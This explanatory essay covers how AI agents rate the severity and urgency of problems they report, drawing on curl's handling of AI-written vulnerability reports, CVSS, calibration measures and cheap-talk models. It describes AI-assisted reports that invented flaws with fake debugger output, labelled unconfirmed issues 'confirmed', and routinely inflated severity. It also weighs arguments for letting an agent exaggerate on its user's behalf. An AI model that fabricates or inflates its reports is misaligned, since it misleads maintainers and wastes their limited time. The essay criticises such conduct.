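# Calibrated severity claims when an AI agent reports problems to humans

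## What a problem report claims and who has to deal with it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as reading files, running programs, filling in forms and sending messages. Agents come across problems during this work and increasingly report them. For example, an agent checking a company's software may find a flaw in a free component that strangers maintain, or an agent handling a warranty claim may notice that the product looks dangerous. The person who receives the report usually didn't ask for it, and has to work out whether the problem is real, how bad it is and whether it can wait. At first they have little information beyond the agent's own account. Roughly speaking, an agent is calibrated if its ratings match what turns out to be true over many reports. If it habitually rates problems too high, its readers spend their time on the wrong things or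 stop reading its reports.

### The user, the agent and the recipient

Suppose a customer asks an agent to get a refund for an electric heater that keeps switching itself off. One of the customer's photographs shows scorch marks around the plug, so the agent claims the refund and also writes to the manufacturer's safety desk. The customer is the user, the person the agent acts for. The safety desk is the recipient, and someone there has to decide what to do about the report.

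The maintainers of curl, the team that looks after the software, received a similar message on 15 September 2026. curl is a free program and code library that moves data across the internet. It has roughly thirty billion installations, by the project's own estimate, in devices such as phones, cars and televisions. Luna Tong of the AI company Anthropic had found a way for a malicious server to attack anyone who uploads data to it with curl. She used the company's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for security holes with AI. Daniel Stenberg, who created curl and still leads it, writes that the team confirmed the flaw within hours. Here Anthropic is the user, the scanner is the agent and curl's security team is the recipient.

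Few recipients are as well prepared as curl's maintainers. The median open-source project has one maintainer, often working in spare time, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk Stenberg gave that winter. Stenberg complained that the effort of writing a security report no longer balances the effort of assessing it. Writing one used to take real work, but with AI it takes almost none. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes and other widely used server software, warned in April 2026 that maintainers can still need hours or even days to evaluate a single low-impact report.

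### Five claims in one message

The message about the heater contains several claims. The plug overheats (existence). It overheats because the cable is too thin for the current (cause). It could set a room on fire (severity). The manufacturer should act this week (urgency). The agent is sure of all this, or is sure of some of it and guessing at the rest (confidence). Any of these can be right while another is wrong, though people tend to read them as a single claim.

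The most obvious mistake a report can make is to claim a problem that doesn't exist. In May 2025 someone sent curl a report of a "novel exploit" in its handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that carries web pages. The report included a demonstration and output from a debugger, a tool for watching a program run. According to Brockmeier, the function it named did not exist in curl and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg admitted he had wasted far too much time on it.

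A report can describe a real problem but give the wrong cause. A customer may blame a heater for scorch marks that a loose wall socket caused, and the manufacturer then spends a week examining the wrong cable. Occasionally an agent mistakes correct behaviour for an error. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes one such finding, from a batch that OSS Scanner sent curl in November 2026. The change the agent proposed would have created the vulnerability it warned of.

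Some reports are right that a problem exists and right about its cause, but wrong about its severity. A bug is any mistake in a program, while a vulnerability is a mistake that an attacker can use to do harm. One reporter noticed that curl could accept a security certificate it should have rejected when the website's name began with a stray dot. The reporter was right, and the curl team fixed the bug in December 2025. But the internet's naming system doesn't allow such names, so somebody would first have to add one by hand to the victim's machine or network. The site would also need a certificate of a particular type, and the attacker would have to be running an impostor of that site. The team judged the risk "lower than LOW" and declined to give the bug a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that decides such disputes,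 which sided with curl in June 2026.

Severity is also different from urgency. Suppose the heater's fault affects a single batch, all of which is still in the manufacturer's warehouse. A fire would be just as bad as before, so the fault is just as severe, but the manufacturer loses nothing by waiting until Monday, provided nobody ships the heaters in the meantime. A grave flaw in a program can likewise wait while the program remains unreleased. A trivial problem can be urgent, such as a wrong telephone number in a manual that goes to the printer at five o'clock.

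Confidence differs from the other four claims because it describes how sure the reporter is of them. In May 2026 curl received an analysis made with Mythos, an Anthropic model with a strong reputation for finding security flaws. It listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". After some hours of investigation, Stenberg's team confirmed only one, of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already covers, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Labelling the five "possible" would have left the maintainers with the same items to check, but given them a more accurate idea of what they were checking. A single word for the whole report also can't show that confidence varies between its claims. An agent that watched a program crash might be close to certain about the crash but have only a hunch that an attacker could turn it into something worse.

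### Severity levels and how CVSS produces them

Security teams commonly rate the severity of software flaws as low, medium, high or critical. The curl team assigns a level by judgement, often by comparing the flaw with others it has handled. Many other organisations derive the level from a score between 0 and 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, an international non-profit for security response teams, owns and maintains CVSS.

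The score comes out of a fixed questionnaire, which Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* sets out for the current version, 4.0. The first group of questions concerns how hard the attack is:

- Attack vector: can the attacker strike from anywhere on the network, only from a neighbouring network, only from the machine itself, or only by physically touching it?
- Privileges required: does the attacker already need an account on the system, and how powerful a one?
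- User interaction: does a victim have to do something, such as open a file?

Two more questions cover how complex the attack is and what conditions must hold before it can work. The second group covers impact, meaning whether the attacker can read data, alter it or disable the system. The person scoring the flaw rates each of these high, low or none, once for the vulnerable system and once for other systems the damage could reach.

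Version 3.1, the previous edition, turned its slightly shorter questionnaire into a number with a formula that one can follow by hand. Each answer has a numerical weight. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, the two parts are:

exploitability = 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × interaction

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

C, I and A stand for confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three kinds of damage. The score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10.

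A flaw scores 9.8 if anyone on the internet can exploit it easily, without an account or a victim's help, and it does the maximum damage of all three kinds. The weights for ease of attack are 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, which give an exploitability score of 3.89. The three impact weights are 0.56 each, which give an impact score of 5.87. The total score is the sum of the two, rounded up. If the attacker must already be on the machine (0.55 in place of 0.85) and hold administrator rights there (0.27 in place of 0.85), the damage is the same, but exploitability drops to 0.80 and the total score to 6.7.

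NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's vulnerability database, classes scores of 0.1 to 3.9 as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 to 10.0 as critical. Two preconditions therefore lowered the example from critical to medium, and an agent that overlooks them will rate it two levels too high even if it understands the code perfectly. Sometimes a precondition means there is no vulnerability at all. CNCF gives the example of software that only someone with full control of the machine can run. If that person can use it to take privileged actions, it isn't a vulnerability, because they could already take those actions without it.

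Version 4.0 dropped the formula. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the designers sorted some 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups, ranked them from least to most severe, and asked experts again where one level should end and the next begin. The resulting score is closer to a stored expert opinion than to a measurement, although the decimal point makes it look like one. Anyone can look up the score by answering the questions, but it is no more reliable than the answers they give.

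When a published vulnerability comes with no details, NVD's analysts assume the worst case and assign a score of 10.0. This is sensible for a public database, where a false alarm is better than a missed threat, but it means that an agent raises the score when it leaves out the preconditions.

Stenberg's team doesn't publish CVSS scores and has little faith in them, but it reasons about preconditions in much the same way. It rated the flaw Tong reported high rather than critical, even though the flaw could in principle let a hostile server run its own code on the victim's computer. For that to happen, the victim has to be uploading about 135 kilobytes to the malicious server, the attacker has to know what type of processor the victim's copy of curl is built for, and blocks of memory have to fall in a particular order that varies between systems. The attacker then has about 23 bytes to work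 with, and a crash is likelier than code execution. Even so, this was only the third flaw the project had rated high since 2021.

None of the numbers apply to a heater, but the questions carry over fairly well: who or what can set off the problem, what must already be true for that to happen, and how much harm would follow.

### Severity and priority

Recipients often deal with the most severe problem first, but severity is a property of the problem, whereas priority is a decision about what someone will work on and when. FIRST makes a similar point about its own system, CVSS, saying that the base score described above measures severity, not risk, and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk. CVSS also has questions for the recipient to answer about whether attackers are using the flaw and how much the affected system matters to the organisation.

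The same flaw can therefore deserve different priorities for different users. The curl team can't know how each application uses its code, so it rates severity "from a pure curl point of view", and Stenberg accepts that people the flaw affects may rate it differently. A bank that uploads files to outside servers all day had reason to treat the September flaw as an emergency, while a company that only downloads could wait for the next routine update.

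Priority also depends on what else is in the queue and who is available to work through it. For the September flaw, the team brought its next release forward by two weeks but decided against anything faster because it feared introducing new mistakes. In July 2026 it had accepted no vulnerability reports from anyone without a paid support contract, because the maintainers needed a rest. No agent could have worked that out from the code. An agent can describe how much harm a problem could do and the consequences of delay, but it rarely knows enough to say what the recipient should do first.

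A rating also affects more people than its first reader. Whenever curl publishes a CVE, security teams around the world start checking and updating their systems. Stenberg considers this a burden that the curl team imposes on others without feeling it, and a reason not to raise the alarm over theoretical problems.

### From invented flaws to inflated ones

curl's recent history shows how quickly all this became pressing. From 2019 the project paid for security reports through a bug bounty, a standing offer of rewards that ran from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. About one report in six used to be a real vulnerability. Then, during 2025, the number of reports more than doubled and a growing share of them were fabrications of the HTTP/3 sort, which people came to call "AI slop". The confirmed share fell below 5%, a figure that Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot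 or Culprit*, cite at the start of their study of 120,918 bug reports. On 26 January 2026 Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, announced that the rewards would stop at the end of the month.

In March curl returned to HackerOne, the reporting platform it had briefly left, still without offering money, and the maintainers were surprised to receive much better reports. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April the confirmed share had recovered to 15 or 16%, while the volume had doubled again. Curl's figures alone can't show whether ending the rewards caused the improvement. The AI tools were improving over the same period, and in early February Stenberg had seen little sign that ending the rewards had made a difference. In an informal poll, maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw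 the same trend.

The reports that fail have changed, even though the confirmed share of 16% looks like a return to normal. For much of 2026, about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports described what the team calls "just a bug", a real mistake in the code that posed no real danger. These take longer to dismiss than fabrications. A maintainer can reject a fabrication on finding that the function doesn't exist, but with a real mistake somebody has to work out whether an attacker could ever exploit it, and even experts aren't always sure. One Friday in April, Stenberg confirmed a report as a vulnerability and retracted the verdict the same day.

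By October Stenberg was describing the situation as "high volume, high quality". Invented flaws had almost disappeared. Most reports now accurately described problems that arise only if a program combines curl's options in an order that nobody is likely to use. Stenberg said the agents and the people running them were "super eager to treat every minor discrepancy as a vulnerability". From 26 October the project asked reporters to file low- and medium-severity problems in its public bug tracker and to keep only high and critical flaws private. Several people objected that a reporter might underrate a dangerous flaw and expose it to attackers. Stenberg thought the risk was small because it was "basically unheard of" for a reporter to understate a problem.

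## What it means for a severity rating to be calibrated

Stenberg's claim that reporters almost never understate a problem is about the direction of their errors. Ratings with no overall bias up or down can still be uninformative, and a recipient who knows that ratings are nearly always one level too high can still find them quite useful. Calibration is a further property, and it is easiest to define for probabilities.

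### From probabilities to labels

If an agent writes "70% likely to be a real vulnerability" on fifty reports and about thirty-five turn out to be real, the agent is calibrated at 70%. One report can't show whether it is calibrated, since even a calibrated agent's 70% claims are wrong about three times in ten.

Severity has several levels, so a full forecast needs several numbers, such as Low 0.2, Medium 0.4, High 0.3 and Critical 0.1. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, set out the strictest standard, auto-calibration. Among all the reports that receive exactly this forecast, 20% must turn out Low, 40% Medium, and so on:

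P(verdict = v, given forecast f) = f(v), for every level v

This is hard to check because few reports share the same four numbers. The usual checks are weaker, and Resin and colleagues use small examples to show how a forecaster can pass one and fail another. Confidence calibration requires only that the level the agent thinks most likely comes true as often as the agent said. Suppose an agent keeps forecasting 40% Low, 30% Medium and 30% High, while the verdicts come out 40% Low, 50% Medium and 10% High. It passes because its 40% for Low was right, even though Medium was the most likely level. Modal calibration requires only that the level the agent picked is the most common verdict. An agent that always claims certainty but is right six times in ten passes that check despite being badly overconfident.

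The stricter definitions of calibration are equivalent when there are only two possible outcomes. Calibration is therefore much easier to check properly for "Is this High or worse?" than for "Which of the four levels is it?", and the first question is often the one the recipient wants answered.

Most agents give a severity label without probabilities. Readers who have seen enough of an agent's reports can still treat the label as a forecast, because they know which verdicts usually follow it. The High label is calibrated if the shares of reports labelled High that are later judged Low, Medium, High and Critical match what the agent has told readers to expect, either directly or through the scale it uses. At a minimum, High should be the most common verdict on those reports. An agent could promise more, for example that at least 60% of its High reports will be judged High or Critical and no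 more than 5% Low.

### An invented record of 200 reports

All 200 reports in this invented record describe real problems. Fabricated reports would need a separate count, because they would test the agent's confidence that a problem exists rather than its severity rating. A record from a project like curl would also need a level below Low for real mistakes that pose no danger.

| Agent's label | Verdict: Low | Medium | High | Critical | Total |
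|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 24 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| Medium | 28 | 26 | 5 | 1 | 60 |
| High | 16 | 38 | 22 | 4 | 80 |
| Critical | 2 | 6 | 12 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 75 | 40 | 15 | 200 |

Reading across each row shows whether that label is calibrated. Of the 80 reports labelled High, 22 received a verdict of High and 38 a verdict of Medium. Only the Low label passes the minimum test, which is that a label's most common verdict matches the label. The most common verdict was Low for reports labelled Medium, Medium for those labelled High, and High for those labelled Critical.

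Reading down a column gives the share of truly High problems that the agent labelled High, which is 22 out of 40, or 55%. Quoting that figure as the chance that a High label is correct would double the true value of 27.5%.

Label totals alone are weaker evidence of calibration. *Narratives Mislead* (2026), a study of how language models rate bug bounty reports, had 77 reports that were truly High. Each of its eight models labelled between 75 and 123 reports High. The model with 75 High labels looks almost perfect by this count, but no model correctly labelled more than 68% of the truly High reports, so at least twenty or so of those 75 labels were wrong.

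The row shares also depend on which problems the agent comes across, so a good record on one project is only a rough guide to the next. If the agent in the invented record rated problems the same way on a project with twice as many Low problems, its High row would gain 16 more Low verdicts, and the share of High reports that prove High or worse would fall from 33% to 27%.

### Agreement, bias, random error and ranking

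Number the levels from 1 (Low) to 4 (Critical), and call the error on each report e = label − verdict. The common measures are then:

exact agreement = share of reports with e = 0

signed bias = average of e

mean absolute error = average size of e, ignoring its sign

random error = √(average of e² − bias²)

In the record, the agent's rating matches the verdict on 82 of 200 reports, is too high on 102 and is too low on 16. On average, the agent rates 0.55 of a level too high. This bias accounts for 0.30 of the average squared error (e²) of 1.03. Removing it would leave a random error of √0.73, or about 0.85 of a level.

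The ranking score covers every pair of reports with different verdicts. The agent gets one point if it gave the worse problem the higher label and half a point if it gave both the same label. Of the 13,825 such pairs here, the agent orders 63% correctly, reverses 11% and ties 26%, for a score of 76%. Guessing would score 50%.

*Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023), which concerns the grading of medical images, names quadratic-weighted kappa as a recommended measure for ordered labels. It compares the average of e² with what the same labels would produce if somebody dealt them out at random, which in this record is 2.00:

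weighted kappa = 1 − 1.03 / 2.00 = 0.485

Two hypothetical agents show how much these measures can differ. One labels every problem Medium. The other labels every problem one level above the problem's verdict, except that a Critical problem stays Critical.

| Measure | Agent in the record | Always Medium | One level too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 41% | 38% | 8% |
| Signed bias | +0.55 | 0 | +0.93 |
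| Mean absolute error | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Random error | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| Ranking | 76% | 50% | 98% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.49 | 0 | 0.60 |

The agent that labels everything Medium doesn't help the recipient decide what to read first. It still has no bias, because the average verdict in this record happens to be exactly Medium. Its mean absolute error is smaller than that of the agent that tried to rate each problem individually. It also passes the minimum calibration test, because Medium is the most common verdict overall.

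Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, found the same thing in a simulation of a volatile asset price. The simulation compared a "statistician", who knew the process behind the price, with a "pessimist", who forecast 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist had the lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97.

The agent that rates a level too high agrees with the recipient only 15 times in 200, but a recipient who knows about this steady bias can subtract a level and be right 185 times. A maintainer who receives one report from an unfamiliar agent doesn't know its bias and has to take the label more or less as it stands.

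Bias and average error also assume that the levels are evenly spaced. If Critical counted as 10 instead of 4, the +0.55 would change. Resin and colleagues prove that the spacing doesn't affect the main kinds of calibration for ordered outcomes, as long as the order stays the same.

Calibration alone isn't enough either. An agent could give every report the same forecast, using the overall shares in the record (35% Low, 37.5% Medium, 20% High, 7.5% Critical). It would be perfectly calibrated but no more helpful than the agent that rates every report Medium. The recipient also needs forecasts that differ between mild and grave problems.

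The ranked probability score measures both at once. For each of the three boundaries between levels, it takes the probability the agent gave to a verdict below the boundary, subtracts 1 if the verdict fell below it and 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. The score is the average of the three, and lower is better. If the verdict is High, a forecast split evenly between High and Critical scores 0.083, while one split evenly between High and Low scores 0.167, because Low is further from High than Critical is. The ordinary Brier score, which adds up squared errors level by level, is the same for both forecasts. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that the ranked score slightly favors symmetric forecasts, which is a much smaller fault than ignoring the distance between levels. The ranked score can also serve as a training reward.

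### A label as a forecast and a label as a decision

The agent from earlier assigns probabilities of 0.2 to Low, 0.4 to Medium, 0.3 to High and 0.1 to Critical. If it has to file a single label, Medium is the natural choice because it is both the most likely level and the median. The probability of Low is only 0.2, but the probability of Medium or lower is 0.6, which is more than half.

Now suppose that each level of over-rating carries a penalty of 1 and each level of under-rating a penalty of 3. The expected penalty for filing Medium is 0.2 for the chance that the problem is Low, 3 × 0.3 for the chance that it is High, and 3 × 2 × 0.1 for the chance that it is Critical, or 1.7 in all. The expected penalty is 2 × 0.2 + 0.4 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.1 for High, 3.9 for Low, and 1.7 for Critical, so High is the best label.

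The agent has learned nothing new about the problem. It has the same beliefs as before, and the label has gone up because it now includes a judgement about which mistakes matter more. In general, the cheapest label is the lowest level at which the running total reaches

cost of under-rating / (cost of under-rating + cost of over-rating)

which is 0.75 in this case. With these beliefs, High becomes the cheapest label once under-rating costs more than one and a half times as much as over-rating, and Critical once it costs more than nine times as much.

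Either label can be an honest answer if the reader knows which question it answers. Gneiting argues that asking for "a forecast" without saying which kind is not meaningful, because some people will report an average, others a median and others a cautious upper figure. A form with a box marked "severity" has the same problem. A recipient could instead ask for "the most likely level", or for "the lowest level that you think the verdict will exceed no more than one time in four". The agent above should answer Medium to the first question and High to the second.

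### Is it better to over-rate than to miss something?

People who defend high ratings usually reason that a false alarm only wastes the time it takes someone to read and dismiss it, whereas a missed flaw could let an attacker into thousands of machines.

A recipient who acts directly on severity labels can be better off with inflated ones if under-rating is worse than over-rating. Suppose the recipient corrects the labels in the 200-report record by replacing each with its most common verdict, so that Medium becomes Low, High becomes Medium, and Critical becomes High. Agreement rises from 41% to 51%. But the original labels contain 128 levels of over-rating and 18 of under-rating, while the corrected ones contain 26 and 86. If each level of under-rating counts three times as much as a level of over-rating, the total weighted error is 182 for the original labels and 284 for the corrected ones.

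Which labels do less harm depends on how much worse it is to underrate a problem than to overrate it, and neither mistake harms the agent. If underrating is less than one and a half times as bad, the corrected labels do less harm. A bank with thousands of machines on the internet might well put the ratio at ten, while a volunteer with a full inbox and one free evening might put it at one. An agent that assumes a ratio of three when it chooses a label imposes that figure on both of them. Neither can undo the adjustment, because a High label might mean "probably High" or "probably Medium, but I'm being careful". A recipient who is also careful may then raise the label a second time.

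Adding up losses report by report also ignores the limit on how many reports the recipient can examine. Suppose the recipient has time for only thirty of the 200 reports. If they take the thirty that the agent labelled Critical, they find 22 problems that are High or worse. If the agent had labelled everything Critical to avoid missing a serious problem, the recipient would have to choose thirty at random and would find only about eight.

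It therefore seems better for the agent to report what it believes and for the recipient to weigh the consequences. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) similarly interprets a forecast's score as the regret of users who act whenever the forecast passes some threshold, averaged over a range of thresholds. The forecaster therefore doesn't need to know any one user's threshold. An agent could simply report "Medium, with about a 40% chance of High or worse". The bank can treat this as an emergency and the volunteer can leave it until the weekend.

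An agent has to make some decisions itself, such as whether to telephone a safety desk at night. To decide, it must assume how bad an unnecessary call would be compared with failing to make a necessary one. It should use the recipient's published weighting if there is one, and otherwise state what it assumed.

### Urgency as expected loss from delay

One can write urgency, the cost of waiting, as an expected loss:

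urgency of a delay = P(harm occurs during the delay that acting now would have prevented) × size of that harm

Suppose a flaw lets an attacker take over a company's file server, and a takeover would cost about $200,000. On Monday nobody is known to be using the flaw, and the agent puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 2,000 per day. The chance over two weeks is 0.7%, so the expected loss from waiting that long is about $1,400. On Thursday criminals start using the flaw, and the agent raises the daily chance to 3%. The two-week chance is now 35%, and the expected loss from waiting is about $69,000. The severity hasn't changed, but the urgency is about fifty times greater. If an emergency fix costs $5,000 in overtime, the company should hold off on Monday but pay for the fix once the attacks begin.

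The US government now sets deadlines in roughly this way. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026), the federal cybersecurity agency, ordered other agencies to fix flaws according to four facts: whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are known to have used the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it gives them partial or total control. The order also ended the requirement to prioritise by CVSS score, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, from a coordination centre for software flaws, lists the deadline for every combination. When attackers can't automate the attack, the deadlines are:

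| Situation | Partial control | Total control |
|---|---|---|
| Not known to be exploited, not reachable | next major upgrade | next major upgrade |
| Not known to be exploited, reachable | 60 days | 14 days |
| Known to be exploited, not reachable | 14 days | 14 days |
| Known to be exploited, reachable | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

Control is the factor in this table closest to severity, and it changes the deadline in only two of the four rows. Known exploitation shortens the deadline in every case. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, an agency can also change its deadline by taking a system off the internet. By CERT/CC's table, that would extend the deadline from three days to fourteen for an exploited flaw that gives total control.

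An agent that has read the code can often judge how much control an attacker would gain and whether the attack could be automated, and it can look up known exploitation in CISA's public catalogue. Reachability, however, depends on the recipient's systems. The agent should therefore give a conditional, dated urgency rating, such as "14 days if the server is reachable from the internet, otherwise your next major upgrade; no known exploitation as of 5 December."

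An urgency rating is calibrated if, over many reports, the losses from delay match the forecasts. Nobody can observe most of those losses, because recipients who act quickly never find out what harm waiting would have done. The probability that a flaw will be exploited is easier to check. If an agent gives each of a hundred flaws a 35% chance of exploitation within two weeks, attackers should exploit about 35 of them in that time. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System already publishes exploitation probabilities daily. However, *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies and found that few report calibration. Most report how well a model ranks exploited flaws above the rest.

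### Choosing the verdict to calibrate against

All of these measures start from a given verdict, so someone must first decide whose verdict to use and which scenario it describes. An agent can be well calibrated to one verdict and badly calibrated to another.

The choice of scenario alone can move a rating by a level or more. For the heater with the scorched plug, the typical outcome may be a ruined plug, and the worst imaginable one a fire that kills a family. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specifies the "reasonable worst-case impact" for the base score. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* explains that "reasonable" means a plausible, high-impact scenario given how people typically install and use the product, not the worst anyone could imagine. By this standard, a rating based on the typical outcome will look too low, and one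 based on the worst imaginable outcome too high. An agent should rate the reasonable worst case, say that it has done so, and mention the typical outcome where it is much milder.

Heaters have no equivalent of CVSS, but the scale of physical harm in CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* would work: minor injuries at worst, major injuries, loss of life, and multiple loss of life.

The recipient knows the product and has to check the report, so their judgment is the obvious standard for a severity rating, though a manufacturer that fears a recall has a motive to call a fault minor. An outside expert has less at stake but usually knows less about how people use the product. For example, NVD's analysts answer only the CVSS questions about the flaw itself, not those about current attacks or a particular organisation.

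Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of flaws that its Claude models have found. Each flaw has up to three severity ratings: Claude's own, made before any outside review; an outside security firm's; and the maintainer's. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a kind of digital seal. The sealed details include Claude's and the firm's ratings at that time, so nobody can later change them unnoticed to fit the maintainer's verdict.

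Maintainers rate only some reports, typically in a published advisory, and the reports they leave unrated may not be a random sample. Suppose the recipients in the 200-report record had not rated the 70 Low problems. The agent's bias on the remaining 130 would be +0.34 instead of +0.55, and it would look much better calibrated only because its worst exaggerations were left out. An outside expert should therefore rate at least a sample of the unrated reports, and the record should keep all the ratings when human judges disagree.

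Later events are a better reference for urgency than for severity. If someone fixes a grave flaw before it causes harm, a correct severity rating will look like a false alarm when judged by what happened. Ullah and colleagues note that even the list of flaws that attackers have used depends on how long one watches and who decides what goes on it. The best available reference for severity is probably the recipient's judgment of the reasonable worst case, or an outside expert's if the recipient gives none or has a motive to understate it. For urgency, it is whether the harm began within a period that the agent named in advance.

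## What an agent owes its user and the person it reports to

The owner of the scorched heater wants a quick refund and wants the manufacturer to take the problem seriously. The safety desk wants to know how dangerous the heater is compared with the other problems reported that morning. If the agent writes "critical" regardless of the facts, it may please the owner but make that comparison harder for the safety desk. The agent works for the owner, so it isn't obvious that it owes the safety desk anything.

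### The argument for an accurate rating

One argument that an agent owes recipients an accurate severity rating has four premises: recipients rely on the rating, can't easily check it, bear the consequences if it is wrong, and didn't choose the agent. Anyone who knowingly puts another person in that position should give them an accurate rating. Each premise fails in some cases.

How much people rely on a reporter's severity rating varies a lot. The curl team judges severity itself after reading a report, but under the project's October rule, the reporter's rating determines whether the report arrives privately or in public. A rating can also set a deadline. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which covers flaws reported from January 2027, the company aims to publish details of a high or critical flaw after 30 days and of any other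 flaw after 45, or when a fix comes out if that is sooner. Rating a medium flaw as high could therefore give a volunteer maintainer fifteen fewer days before publication. Anthropic reduces this risk by generally accepting the maintainer's view when the two disagree about severity.

An inflated severity rating does little harm when a problem is quick to check, as some are. For example, anyone can call a phone number to see whether the manual lists it correctly. But it usually takes longer to check how severe a problem is than whether it exists, as the curl team found with its "just a bug" reports.

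An agent's errors about severity can also harm people other than the recipient of its report. If the agent underrates a software flaw, the people who use the software suffer more than the maintainer does. Recipients also differ, since a manufacturer that sold a dangerous heater has less cause to complain about an exaggerated report than a volunteer who gave software away. In every case, though, the harm falls on someone other than the agent.

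The last premise is strongest for volunteers. A company that opens a support desk has at least invited reports, though presumably not exaggerated ones. Users who dislike their agent can switch to another, but a maintainer can only ignore its reports or close the inbox to everyone, as curl more or less did in July.

The argument supports a duty to be accurate as well as honest. If an agent sincerely but wrongly believes that every flaw it finds is critical, the maintainer loses as much time as if it had lied. The recipient therefore needs ratings that are right on average, and part of the duty falls on the developer, who can measure the agent's record and correct it. But the agent doesn't have to serve the recipient's other interests. For example, it needn't argue the manufacturer's side of a refund dispute.

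### The case for taking the user's side

One could argue that an agent may exaggerate severity on its user's behalf, since a lawyer presses a client's interests and nobody calls it deceit. Experienced recipients already discount what reporters tell them, so a little exaggeration might cancel out. A report with a modest rating may also go unread. Reporters of AI-discovered bugs often get no reply, and an agent that writes "medium" while everyone else writes "critical" could be letting its user down.

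The comparison with a lawyer is weaker than it looks. In court, the other side knows that the lawyer is partisan and usually has its own lawyer, and a judge hears both. A maintainer reading email alone has no lawyer or judge. The other two objections concern what happens when a recipient expects exaggeration, which economists have studied for decades.

### A model of cheap talk

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on it. A severity label without evidence is close to what economists call "cheap talk", a message that the sender gives up nothing by sending and the receiver can't verify.

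*Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) gives an example with four possible states, which can stand for the four severity levels: Low at 0, Medium at 0.25, High at 0.5 and Critical at 0.75. The recipient wants to give each problem attention equal to its severity, while the sender wants it to get 3/16 (about 0.19) more. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the attention the problem gets and the attention that side wanted.

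If the recipient believes every label, a sender who labels a Low problem honestly gets no attention, which is 0.19 too little. Calling it Medium gets 0.25, which is only 0.06 too much, so the sender lies. Senders with Medium and High problems have the same reason to exaggerate by one level. The recipient soon notices that Medium often means Low and stops believing the labels, so honest reporting of all four levels can't last.

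Which reporting schemes can last depends on how common each severity level is. Given the mix of verdicts in the invented record of 200 reports, only one grouping of neighbouring levels informs the recipient and gives no sender a reason to lie. In that grouping, senders report either "Low" or "worse than Low", and the recipient assigns the worse group its average severity, 0.38. A sender with a Low problem who lied would overshoot the estimate they want by 0.20, slightly more than the 0.19 they lose by telling the truth. But no sender can credibly tell the recipient that a problem is Critical rather than Medium, which is what the recipient most needs to know.

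The sender is also worse off under the two-group arrangement. In the example, its average loss is 0.055, compared with 0.035 if every label were honest and the recipient believed it. Wolitzky shows that this holds generally for losses of this kind. Both sides prefer more informative messages, even though the sender always wants more attention than the recipient will give. A user who wants an agent on their side should therefore prefer one that can't exaggerate, provided recipients know that it can't.

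If severity is measured on a continuous scale and every value is equally likely, the messages divide the scale into bands, each wider than the one below it by four times the sender's bias. If the sender wants an extra 0.05 of attention on a scale from 0 to 1, the most informative arrangement has three bands with boundaries at 0.13 and 0.47, so the top band covers more than half the scale. If the bias reaches 0.25, only one band remains and the message carries no information. Real senders and recipients don't calculate like this, but the same effect arises as long as the recipient learns from experience.

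### When everyone expects exaggeration

Lying usually harms the liar in some way, such as through a damaged reputation or a guilty conscience. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, modeled a penalty that rises faster and faster with the size of the lie. Almost every sender in the model still exaggerates, and the receiver expects this and discounts the claims. As the penalty for any given lie increases, reports come close to the truth.

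A receiver who expects exaggeration marks reports down, reading a High as Medium, and so isn't fooled on average. But this hurts anyone who reports honestly, because the receiver treats an honest High as Medium too. The user of an honest but unknown agent can lose out. This is the best argument for letting an agent exaggerate, and it may well be correct for a newcomer's first few reports.

The discount also fails at the top of the scale. A Critical problem can't be rated any higher, so senders with somewhat milder problems rate theirs Critical too, and in Kartik's model the receiver can't tell them apart. In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) found that a sophisticated receiver can decode every exaggerated message exactly when the scale has no upper limit, but CVSS stops at 10.

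Some recipients don't discount exaggerated claims at all. Kartik and colleagues describe a financial analyst whose audience includes both sophisticated and credulous investors. The sophisticated investors work out the truth, while the credulous ones take the inflated recommendation literally and overreact. In one version of the model, the analyst gets exactly the average response they wanted, at the credulous investors' expense. In software, the bank's security team would be like the sophisticated investors, and a volunteer who has never seen an AI-written report would be like the credulous ones.

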